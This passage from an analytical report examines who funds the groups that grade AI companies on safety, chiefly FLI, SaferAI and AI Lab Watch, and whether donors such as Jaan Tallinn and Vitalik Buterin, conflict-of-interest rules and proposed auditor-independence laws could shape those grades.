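Anthropic also gives money as a company. In July 2026 it announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action, the advocacy group, and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election (Anthropic 2026). Public First Action does not grade developers, so these gifts matter more for Anthropic's influence over AI policy than for the ratings.

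### How a shareholder could affect a grade

A donor who owns shares in an AI company gains if the company's reputation improves, but can influence its rating only with access to the grader. The donor's motive and opportunity therefore need separate tests.

A shareholding donor's financial motive to inflate a company's grade is weaker than it looks. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of shares, and raising the company's grade from a C+ to a B would increase its value by 0.01%. The donor would gain $100,000, which is little to a billionaire and not worth the risk of a scandal. The donor could have far more at stake if grades influenced regulation. If a run of bad grades helped to pass a law that cut the company's value by 10%, the donor would lose $100 million.

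But Tallinn's place on FLI's board is hard to explain as a way of protecting his investment in Anthropic. In October 2025, FLI organized a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and such a ban could destroy much of the return investors expect from Anthropic. He could still think well of the people he chose to back, and that would affect his judgment in a way that examining his financial interests wouldn't reveal.

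A donor could try to influence the reviewers, the staff who prepare the evidence, or the choice of rater. FLI's reviewers are volunteers, so a donor cannot threaten their salaries. Averaging also limits the effect of any one reviewer. If one of four reviewers raised Anthropic's grade in a domain by a full letter as a favour, the domain score would rise by 0.25 and the overall score, which averages six domains, by about 0.04. That could still matter near a grade boundary. Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of 2.7, the usual value of a B-. Because FLI keeps individual grades confidential, an outsider could not spot a reviewer who consistently favoured one company.

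The staff can affect the result more, since they choose the reviewers and the indicators. A donor on the board could propose a friendly reviewer or question an indicator on which Anthropic does badly. No published evidence shows that Tallinn has done either. FLI could dispel suspicion more easily if it disclosed whether he takes any part in decisions about the index.

Shared ideas alone could lead raters to favour Anthropic. Transformer observed that many organizations monitoring Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with its staff. These people may also share its idea of what a responsible developer does. Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks in 2023, and such frameworks are now one of the six domains FLI grades and the only thing SaferAI grades. Anthropic should do well when raters reward a practice it helped to invent. Raters might reward the practice because it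 reduces risk or because people around them admire it.

SaferAI's scores offer little evidence that it favors Anthropic, though. Its researchers took their criteria largely from older industries and put Anthropic only one percentage point ahead of OpenAI, its main competitor. If shared ideas are raising Anthropic's score, they are raising OpenAI's almost as much.

### Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F

FLI's July 2026 index counts against the view that its reviewers protect Anthropic. They gave the company a C+ and listed it among the four that had weakened earlier commitments to pause development. Axios reported that the reviewers called these changes "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Karnofsky, who has many ties to the donors, had led the work on Anthropic's revised policy. The report also drew attention to companies that once broadly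 prohibited military work. "Boy oh boy has that changed," said Tegmark, who pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Such heavy criticism is evidence against favoritism, but it doesn't rule it out. A panel that was harsh on every company but slightly kinder to Anthropic would have produced the same table as an impartial panel that thought Anthropic the best of a poor group. Anthropic still came first, and its rank may matter more than its grade. Customers choosing a supplier and engineers choosing an employer have to pick from the companies that exist, so for them even a C+ is a recommendation if it is the highest grade on the list.

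Ranking the companies alongside their ties to donors does not resolve this:

| Company | Tie to a donor who has supported FLI | FLI grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tallinn and Moskovitz invested | C+ |
| OpenAI | Tallinn and Musk were early backers; Moskovitz and Tuna gave to its nonprofit arm | C |
| Google DeepMind | Tallinn and Musk invested in DeepMind before Google owned it | C |
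| Meta | Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta | D+ |
| xAI | Musk founded it | F |

The top four places went to companies with some tie to FLI's past or present donors, while the four companies missing from the table took four of the bottom five. This pattern could arise without bias, because Tallinn and Moskovitz were looking for founders who took AI risk seriously, and companies with such founders should also do better with an honest panel. Several of the ties are old, and Musk's early support for OpenAI ended in a lawsuit. The closest tie in the table is between Musk and xAI, which received a failing grade.

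xAI's F does show that a gift to FLI in its first years did not buy its donor a pass a decade later. It cannot show much about Anthropic. A panel that favoured Anthropic would have no reason to spare a competitor, and FLI no longer needs Musk's money. The ranking also changed while his gift stayed the same: xAI had been fourth in the previous edition and fell to seventh. It did not answer FLI's 2026 survey, so the panel had less evidence for which to give it credit.

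## The defence that freedom from company money is what counts

Raters can concede that their donors hold strong opinions about AI, and even shares in AI companies, and still argue that any other way of paying for ratings would be worse. Somebody has to pay the people who write the surveys, read the companies' policies and compile the evidence. The companies under review have the strongest interest in the result, so they are the worst source of that money. Governments have been slow to provide it, which leaves philanthropy.

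Nonprofits make parts of this case when they explain their own funding. The Future of Life Institute says its endowment from Vitalik Buterin helps guarantee its independence. METR says independent funding helps it keep its research accurate. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing.

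A company wants its own grade to go up, and it knows on publication day whether it did. If it pays the rater, it can stop paying when the grade doesn't rise. A donor who fears AI in general has no obvious favourite among the companies and would hardly notice if Mistral got a D instead of an F. The difference is smaller when a donor has invested in one of the companies, as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz did in Anthropic, but even that donor would interfere only if they cared enough about a single grade.

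The complaint about governments is fair. FLI published its first grades in December 2024. Illinois has since passed the only US AI law that requires outside audits (DLA Piper, 2026), and that requirement starts in January 2028. California and New York also regulate large developers, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, their laws only make companies describe how they use outside assessors.

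Philanthropy is not the only alternative to company money. METR has a paid contract with the European AI Office and lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders. FLI refuses money from any government, so slow governments do not explain its reliance on donors. Government funding can be awkward, though. A rater relying on US federal grants in September 2026 would have depended on an administration that was publicly attacking effective altruists.

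Insurers and investors might also pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a developer's risks. Brundage told Kahn that he often talks to insurers, and one specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to his institute. But an insurer can use FLI's public grades for free, and if it commissions its own assessment, it has little reason to share the results with competitors.

Companies and philanthropists have pooled money in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which is worth more than $10 million and pays for independent safety research and work on standardized outside testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, and so did Tallinn. Pooling makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but it offers less protection to an evaluator whose findings embarrass the whole industry. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, administered the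 fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the forum, which is the companies' own industry body, took over.

### When a campaigner keeps the score

Campaigning groups in other fields also publish scores, and they rely on readers being able to check those scores. Transparency International campaigns against corruption and publishes a widely quoted index of it. Reporters Without Borders defends journalists and ranks countries by press freedom.

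The League of Conservation Voters, an American environmental group, makes a good test case because its scoring is simple. It endorses candidates, campaigns against those it considers worst for the environment, and since the 1970s has published a scorecard on members of Congress. The League picks a set of recorded votes, decides which side of each was better for the environment, and reports how often each member took that side. An absence counts against the member, so Senator John McCain scored 0% in 2007, when he was running for president and missed all 15 of the selected Senate votes.

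Many readers would call that unfair. The scorecard lists each vote, so they could see that McCain had been absent 15 times rather than voting against the environment. A reader who disliked the rule on absences could ignore the score without knowing anything about the League's donors.

Bias in which votes the League picks is harder to spot. Suppose a senator takes the environmental side in 45 of 60 votes, or 75%. If a group scores only the 15 most divisive votes, and she took its side in five of them, her score is 33%. She looks like an opponent even though every entry on the scorecard is accurate. A critic can still count all 60 votes in the congressional record.

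The comparison helps SaferAI more than FLI, because SaferAI publishes its reasoning for each score, while FLI publishes the evidence but not how any one reviewer turned it into a grade. Both have worse evidence to work from than the congressional record. Congress records how its members vote whether or not they want it to, but AI companies decide for themselves much of what outsiders see. FLI also has a version of the McCain problem, because four of the nine companies in its latest index did not answer the survey and reviewers had to decide how to interpret that.

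### What FLI's rules cover

As of late 2026, FLI's ban on donations from AI companies also covers Big Tech and all governments. FLI depends on new gifts less than most nonprofits do. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, more than half of it on grants to other charities. It did only limited fundraising that year and covered the difference from its endowment, so a donor would find it hard to threaten the index by withholding the next year's donation. Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions.

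An endowment does not make the Future of Life Institute (FLI) independent of its own cause. If anything, it removes a check, because an organization that seldom has to ask for money can keep campaigning after its supporters lose interest. It also makes the five directors more important, since few outsiders can put pressure on them. In early 2025 FLI listed them as Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, and Krakovna was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. FLI's ban on company donations does not apply to a director's shares or salary.

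The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) is supposed to deal with ties like these. It covers directors, officers, committee members and staff, and defines a potential conflict as any personal, professional or financial interest that might influence someone's judgment on FLI's behalf, or might appear to. A director with a potential conflict must tell the board the facts and leave the room while the others decide whether the conflict is real. If they decide it is, the director may give them information but must leave again before the final discussion and vote.

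Most of the policy covers deals, such as buying services from a director's company or setting an officer's pay. Before approving a deal, the board must consider whether it is fair and whether FLI could get better terms elsewhere. Those tests make no sense for a letter grade. But the policy also sets a general standard for "all transactions and decisions", under which nobody may use a position at FLI to further outside interests or a personal agenda. On a plain reading, a director with Anthropic shares would have a potential conflict to disclose if the board ever discussed how to grade Anthropic.

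The policy offers weaker protection against conflicts of interest among staff, who choose the companies, indicators and reviewers and so do most to shape the index. Staff count as "interested persons", but the steps for disclosing a conflict and leaving the room apply only to directors, officers and committee members. Staff are also not on the list of people who receive the policy each year.

The policy does not mention outside reviewers. Its section on outside experts is about advisers who help the board set pay or carry out periodic reviews of FLI's affairs. FLI says it picked its reviewers partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, but the policy includes no test of that claim and no procedure for a reviewer who later acquires a conflict.

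Also under the policy, an FLI director who helps run another nonprofit that seeks money from the same donors does not have a conflict of interest for that reason alone. This exception is sensible in a policy meant mainly to stop people from profiting at FLI's expense. But critics of the raters object to shared donors, and the policy neither supports nor rebuts that objection.

### The case for binding rules

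Some specialists think good intentions and a ban on company money are not enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors, who would see a company's confidential material and check whether its safety claims are true. Two of the paper's many co-authors, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, work at SaferAI, though they may not agree with every claim in it.

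Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor hold no direct financial stake in a company it assesses and keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait out a cooling-off period, and an auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. They do not think this last rule is enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract or its access to the company's models. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

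They wrote these rules for auditors, but raters would struggle to meet several of them. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and then graded it, and the rules would forbid that mix of advice and assessment. FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, while Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. After OpenAI's subpoenas, however, FLI's reviewers might hesitate to put their names to a failing grade.

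The proposed limit on relying on one client would be the hardest requirement to meet if it applied to donors. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. With a 15% limit on donors, a rater would need at least seven, none giving much more than the others. Few raters could find seven such donors among people who worry about AI risk.

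Brundage and colleagues admit that strict rules could leave too few auditors. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and there are so few leading developers that an auditor might struggle to get less than 15% of its income from each. They would let shareholders work on an audit but not lead it. Where a long cooling-off period is impractical, they would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical parts of an audit. They want auditors to justify and disclose any such exception.

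### How other organizations handle the money

Organizations that test AI models have already had to decide whether to let developers pay them. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and turns down any gift made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company, so no developer can punish it by cutting its budget. The ban on gifts is wider than the one METR described to Transformer earlier in the year.

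A developer could still cut off METR's access. METR uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text AI companies normally charge for, and sometimes tests models that the public cannot use. Losing that access could hurt METR more than losing a fee. METR also has to keep secrets in return for access. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that METR applies to its relationships with developers and to funding, among other things. METR says that if it cannot remove a conflict of interest, it discloses the conflict in the relevant reports.

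Refusing company money also makes METR rely more on donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR must compete with AI companies for staff, because judging the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work there. Donations have to cover their salaries, and some of METR's donors follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

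Apollo Research, which also tests models, takes the opposite view. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally charges its clients the market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. The last rule makes favours harder to hide, because a company cannot reward a lenient report with an unrelated grant or investment. Apollo needs donors less than METR does, but a company that dislikes its report can hire another evaluator.

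FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* describes a compromise in which the organization charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that its donors don't subsidize them, but limits their payments to 10% of its annual revenue. Losing a developer that paid the full 10% would hurt FAR.AI but not close it. The limit doesn't cover how much may come from a single philanthropist.

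Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing and plans a few pilot audits of its own. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal by its launch in January 2026. It takes no cash from leading developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists offers of credits from five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

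Unlike METR, AVERI accepts gifts from developers' non-executive staff. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some may well be giving against their employer's wishes, but an employee with shares also gains if the employer does well in an audit. Because METR bans such gifts, it doesn't have to guess donors' motives.

No donor provides a majority of AVERI's money. That is a much looser limit than the 10% or 15% that its founder's paper discusses for clients, since a donor who supplied 45% would pass. AVERI also aims to make audits universal, and some of its funders would benefit if it succeeded. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, writes standards for AI and wants auditors to check that companies meet them.

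Some organizations accept ties and disclose them. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page, and says it may leave out paid projects worth less than $30,000. The gifts listed with amounts total about $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving provided about 96%. Disclosure lets readers calculate this dependence but does not reduce it. SaferAI does not name all its funders, so readers cannot make the same calculation for it.

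A fixed dollar threshold for disclosing gifts suits large budgets better than small ones. For Epoch, which received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone, an unlisted gift of $69,000 hardly matters. The Midas Project brought in less than $75,000 in a year, so the same threshold could let it leave nearly all its income unexplained. A threshold set as a share of annual income would work for both.

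Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, so it is less tied to a cause than FLI, but it has closer financial ties to AI companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all been clients, and Epoch invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a project.

Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, works best when one person has a conflict and colleagues do not. Apollo uses it for anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation, much as FLI does for its directors. Recusal cannot help a rater that gets 60% of its budget from one donor, because everyone on staff has the same interest in keeping that donor and nobody would be left to decide. It also cannot help when the whole staff shares a belief about AI risk.

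### Auditor independence in law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) turns some of these rules into legal duties. Developers of the most heavily trained models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which has to describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its personnel have.

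These provisions only partly protect the auditor's independence from the company. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement Brundage and colleagues warn about. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. Its audit provisions set no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. They also don't cover donors, so a nonprofit auditor could rely on gifts from a developer's employees as long as it had no financial interest in the developer itself.

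A developer must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report, but may black out trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. A lenient audit could therefore be hard to detect.

Illinois's audits will not replace ratings, because an auditor will check whether a developer follows the law and the safety framework it wrote. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it, while SaferAI would mark the same framework down.

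California's AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, would instead require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of them and take reports of misconduct. An employee who saw her firm change a finding to please a client could report it to the agency. The register would do less about an auditor who is merely reluctant to upset a client, because there may be nothing to report.

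## Who pays the raters, and whether donors can steer them

Raters face no funding rules like those the Illinois act sets for auditors, so outsiders have to piece together the raters' finances from tax filings, lobby registers and donors' announcements. Most of the traceable money comes from Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn. Buterin gave FLI a very large sum in cryptocurrency in 2021, and FLI still relies on it. Tallinn finances the largest known grants to SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and he also sits on FLI's board.

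| Rater | Source of the money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Elon Musk, 2015 | $10 million (reported) | FLI reported $2.1 million in donations from all sources that year |
| FLI | Open Philanthropy, up to 2020 | $1.9 million | Six grants |
| FLI | Vitalik Buterin, 2021 | $665.8 million on paper | Worth roughly $390–540 million to FLI in the end |
| FLI | Lightcone Foundation, 2025 | About €38.5 million | Received |
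| SaferAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $95,000 | Recommended |
| SaferAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $311,000 | Recommended, including a $111,000 matching pledge |
| SaferAI | Adam Gleave, through Manifund | Most of about $125,000 | Allocated |
| AI Lab Watch | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $371,000 | Recommended, with $170,000 awarded early |

### Where FLI's money comes from

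FLI was a small organization for its first seven years. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show $13.5 million in donations from 2014 to 2020 and no spending on salaries. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts Musk's 2015 gift at $10 million, several times what FLI reported receiving that year. Musk may have paid in instalments, or some of the money may have gone to researchers without passing through FLI's accounts.

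Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists six grants to FLI, totalling nearly twice the $1 million that Fortune reported. The last, for $176,000 in 2020, equalled more than a third of FLI's donations that year, so losing Open Philanthropy's support could have hurt FLI.

Buterin's gift changed this within a year. Bordelon (2024) reported in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that FLI still had only about two dozen employees three years later. The usual figure for the gift, $665.8 million, fits the donations FLI declared for 2021, but FLI never had that much to spend. It lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, and its *Statements of Financial Position* show another $150.8 million in investment losses in 2022. If both losses came entirely from Buterin's tokens, the gift was worth about $390 million to FLI. If FLI had already sold the tokens by 2022 and that year's loss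 came from whatever it bought instead, the tokens brought in about $540 million.

| Year | Donations | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
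| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

In 2022, FLI moved most of the money out of its accounts by granting $372.7 million to other organizations, including the Lightcone Foundation, a new charity run by FLI's leaders. A copy of its 2022 tax filing on Siviq, a site that publishes nonprofits' records, shows that the foundation received $162.6 million from related organizations. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists FLI as the donor, though it wrongly dates the grant to 2025.

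Some of that money now returns to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) each year. German law requires lobbyists to register their funding, and FLI's entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows donations of just under €38.5 million for 2025. The Lightcone Foundation gave all but €20,000 to €40,000 of it. Outside donors now provide very little of FLI's money, though its website mentions more than 1,800 donations from "a wide range of donors", which may be a fair count of the gifts. In 2024, the year of FLI's latest available tax filing, individual and new donors gave $85,000, according to an earlier version of its finances page. FLI took in $21.1 million that year.

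FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to grants to other charities and $19.5 million to its own staff, contractors, media, events and offices. Its published accounts list spending by type rather than by project, so they don't show what the index costs.

### Who controls the endowment

In 2022 the Lightcone Foundation had four directors, all of whom also sat on FLI's five-member board: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. The foundation counted only one of them as independent for tax purposes, presumably Tallinn, the Anthropic investor, since the other three drew salaries from FLI. The tax form's test of independence mainly covers pay and business dealings with the charity, so a director can pass it while owning shares in a company that the charity will later grade.

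The foundation held $147.7 million at the end of 2022. That sum would cover about three years of FLI's spending at the 2025 rate, or seven and a half years if FLI stopped making grants. Investment returns and other grants may have changed the balance substantially since then.

About $11.6 million of the total was in "closely held equity", meaning shares in companies with few owners. The filing doesn't list the companies. FLI's ban on donations from AI developers doesn't cover its endowment's investments, though nothing in the filing indicates that any of these shares were in a developer.

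The Lightcone Foundation is the one funder that could steer FLI by threatening to stop giving. FLI's net assets at the end of 2024 would have lasted about six weeks at its 2025 rate of spending. But at least in 2022, the people who would have to make that threat already governed FLI.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have raised money in the more usual way, by applying for it. In 2025 Tallinn was the only funder behind the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the guidance for 2026 applicants describe these steps:

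1. An applicant fills in a form, which also requests a speculation grant. This is an early payment that guarantees the application a place in the round. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses, approve the requests. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
2. Recommenders evaluate the applications. In 2025 there were twelve, with six on the main track and three each on tracks devoted to fairness and freedom. Each recommender states the marginal value of money to each applicant, meaning how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant already has a given amount. Recommenders discuss their figures and revise them.
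3. Tallinn states how much he would value letting each recommender direct the next dollar.
4. Software uses both sets of figures to simulate many ways of delegating the budget and produces a sum for each applicant. It also includes an artificial recommender whose valuations are the average of everyone else's.
5. Tallinn may adjust the amounts before the fund publishes them.

A simplified, invented example shows how the first two sets of judgments combine. Suppose a funder has $200,000 to divide between a rater and a laboratory, in blocks of $50,000. The first recommender values the rater's first block at 9 and its second at 6, and no block for the laboratory at more than 5. The second values the laboratory's first three blocks at 8, 7 and 3, and any block for the rater at 1. If the funder trusts them equally, each allocates two blocks, and the rater gets $100,000 even though the second recommender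 saw little value in funding it. If the funder instead lets the first recommender allocate only one block and the second allocate three, the rater gets $50,000, so the funder has halved the rater's grant without expressing any opinion of the rater.

SaferAI depended on enthusiastic recommenders in 2025. Recommenders on the freedom track accounted for $307,000 of its $311,000, and those on the fairness track for the other $4,000. Neither the main track nor the artificial average recommender contributed anything. The fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so this isn't a sign that anything went wrong, but SaferAI could lose nearly all of this support if two or three people changed their minds.

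The Survival and Flourishing Fund named two of the three freedom-track recommenders: Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics, and Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reproduced OpenAI's subpoena requests. The third chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether that person has ties to a developer. The fund says applicants can expect different recommenders each round, but its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also lists Watson and Mowshowitz on the freedom track.

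The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results of running the simulation with more money. SaferAI would also have received more, with an extra $70,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger and an extra $240,000 if it had been $15 million larger.

AI Lab Watch had wider support, with $276,000 from the main track and $94,000 from the freedom track. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure was to receive the money on its behalf. Lightcone Infrastructure is separate from the Lightcone Foundation, which holds FLI's endowment.

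These figures qualify Zach Stein-Perlman's description of AI Lab Watch as "unfunded", which dates from its launch the year before. The speculation grant was $170,000 of the $371,000. The fund's list does not show how much of the other $201,000 he received.

### Where Tallinn's own judgment enters

The process spares Tallinn from assessing every applicant himself, but he still makes several large decisions. He sets out his priorities at the start of a round, has a say in who the speculators are, and decides how far to trust each recommender. The last decision can move a lot of money. The fund had planned to spend $2 million to $4 million through the freedom track in 2025, but the track's recommenders directed $14 million, presumably because Tallinn valued their judgment highly.

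Tallinn also controls the total. The fund first estimated that the 2025 round would distribute $10 million to $20 million, and later expected to distribute $34.9 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, which go back to a $2 million round in late 2019, often show totals above the estimate. When an applicant narrowly misses out, the reason may therefore be the size of Tallinn's budget rather than the recommenders' opinion of the applicant.

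His final adjustments are the hardest part to check, because the published list breaks each sum down by track but does not mark the amounts he changed. A reader therefore cannot tell whether he raised or cut a rater's grant. He can also talk to recommenders outside the process and fund organizations it did not endorse.

The 2025 list supports the critics' premise that the same donors pay for research, lobbying, journalism and ratings. Besides the raters SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, it includes $783,000 for Tarbell, which pays journalists to cover AI; $516,000 for the advocacy group Encode; and about $1 million for a policy center at RAND. But the two raters together account for only 2% of the money recommended. The list also includes $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, so Tallinn funds groups with differing politics.

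### Recommended money and paid money

The fund warns that Tallinn may not complete a recommended grant if the logistics prove difficult or slow. He pays matching pledges only to the extent that the recipient raises money elsewhere.

SaferAI chose a one-to-one match with a deadline of 31 December 2025, so to collect the full $111,000 it had to raise the same amount from other donors by then. Without any matching donations it would get $200,000, of which the speculators had awarded $90,000 early. The $311,000 is therefore the most SaferAI could receive, and the fund published that figure before anyone could know whether SaferAI would get all of it.

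Applicants had a reason to accept this risk, because the software ranked them higher if they took some of their funding as a pledge. It counted the benefit of the outside money they would have to attract. The fund says the pledges are partly meant to make recipients more independent. A rater with ten donors is safer than a rater with one if a donor leaves. But if the new donors come from the same circle as Tallinn, the rater will still have trouble with all of them when it reaches a conclusion that circle dislikes.

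### SaferAI's other funders

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, is one of the few other SaferAI donors whose name is public. He had about $125,000 left to distribute through Manifund, a platform that lets selected people make grants with other donors' money, and he gave most of it to SaferAI. In explaining the grant, he praised SaferAI as a reputable source on AI risk management but worried that its inexperienced leadership team had taken on too many projects. He wrote that he had no significant relationship with anyone there and knew Siméon Campos only from occasional chats at conferences.

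The grant description refers to AI companies' lobbying "to actively obstruct safety standards proposed by civil society". A donor who accepts that description is backing a rater in a dispute with the companies it rates. This fits the critics' claim that donors choose recipients who share their outlook. But Gleave was paying for technical standards and policy advice as well as ratings, and his reasoning does not address what grade any company should get.

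According to the same page, SaferAI has several institutional and private funders "from the wider AI safety space" but can't publish a detailed list of them "for various reasons", though it might be able to give more details in private. Readers therefore can't add up its income. Campos had also been working without a salary and living on other grants, which the page doesn't identify. A donor who supported him personally might not appear in SaferAI's own accounts.

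Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. They may want to keep their names out of subpoenas like OpenAI's or, if they work in the industry, fear for their jobs. But SaferAI's undisclosed funders could include an employee of a company it grades, and readers couldn't take that into account. If SaferAI graded its own disclosure of funders by the standards it applies to developers, it would score badly.

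The known grants are large compared with SaferAI's plans. Its leaders told Manifund that the next $300,000 would pay for machine learning researchers and research assistants, give more work to senior part-time staff, and put Campos on the payroll. The fund's 2025 recommendation was about the same size. SaferAI could lose several jobs without a grant like that, so its staff have reason to care what the fund's recommenders think.

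### Raters that must reapply

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not guarantee repeat support, and recipients must apply again for each round, which takes six to eight months. The main deadline for 2026 was 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations in September. SaferAI updated its ratings in July. If it had applied again, it was grading Anthropic while people working for an Anthropic investor were deciding whether to fund SaferAI.

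Staff who wanted to please their funder, Tallinn, would first have to work out what grade he would like, which isn't obvious because he invested in Anthropic but also helps govern FLI. They would also have to please recommenders who don't all agree with him, including some they can't identify.

A rater that has to reapply for funding probably feels more pressure on questions where its donors clearly agree. Few donors would object to one company getting a C rather than a C+, but many might object if the rater concluded that safety frameworks don't reduce risk, or that worries about catastrophe are exaggerated. A rater that reached such a conclusion would face this pressure even if every recommender judged applications honestly, because most people see less value in work they think is mistaken.

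FLI's staff don't face this pressure because FLI has an endowment. If they angered every philanthropist in the field, they would only need to worry about their own directors.

### Buterin's gift and Tallinn's vote

Buterin's donation to FLI is a useful test of whether a very large donor automatically gets control. On 13 March 2026 he complained on X that people kept bringing up the old donation and "connecting me to various policy actions that they take", and said he wanted to clarify his connection to FLI and where he agreed and disagreed with it. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he denied any part in running FLI and said the gift did not mean he endorsed all its policies.

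The accounts make Buterin's denial of influence credible, though a donor with hidden influence would also deny it. His gift came without conditions, and he could not take it back. FLI received $21,898 in total donations in 2022, so he wasn't using further payments to control it. FLI's leaders might still want to stay on good terms with him in the hope of another large gift. If so, that did not stop them from adopting policies that he felt the need to distance himself from.

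Buterin's money greatly affected the ratings, even without giving him control, because it helped determine who would grade AI developers. FLI's spending rose from less than $500,000 in 2020 to $16.1 million in 2021. On its earlier budget, FLI could hardly have hired the staff who compile the index or paid for the campaigns that critics complain about. Nothing suggests that Buterin cared what grades the developers got.

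Tallinn has given FLI far less money than Buterin has, but he has much more say in what it does. According to Fortune (2020), his early investment in DeepMind first made him worry that AI might destroy humanity. FLI does not pay him to serve as a director. It says he has donated "in the past", which suggests that his influence today comes from his vote and his standing with colleagues. The other four directors can outvote him, but after more than a decade on the board he may be able to persuade them before a vote.

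FLI has changed how it describes Jaan Tallinn's role. On the earlier version of its finances page, FLI said that the board and staff decided policy positions together, and that donors had no influence on them "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". On the current page, staff develop the positions and the board makes sure they fit FLI's mission, with Tallinn taking part as one of five directors. The new wording makes both the board and Tallinn sound less powerful. FLI may have changed how it works or may only be describing it more carefully. Both versions are about policy positions, which don't include the index's grades, and neither covers who has a say over the index.

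At SaferAI, by contrast, Tallinn can affect the budget through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) but has no known vote on decisions. No published record shows him using either position to change a grade. FLI could help settle whether he has done so by publishing any board decisions about the index. SFF recommenders are free to publish the figures they submitted. If those on the freedom track did, readers could see how highly they valued SaferAI and get a better idea of how much of the $311,000 was due to Tallinn.

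## Whether the raters' campaigning enters the grades

A rater that doesn't need to please its donors may still want its grades to help a cause. FLI runs petitions and national advertising about AI, while SaferAI works on technical standards and advises policymakers. Campaigning and grading overlap most visibly in FLI's July 2026 index, where three of the 37 indicators concern a petition FLI organized, a survey FLI wrote and the companies' positions on AI laws.

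### What FLI campaigns for

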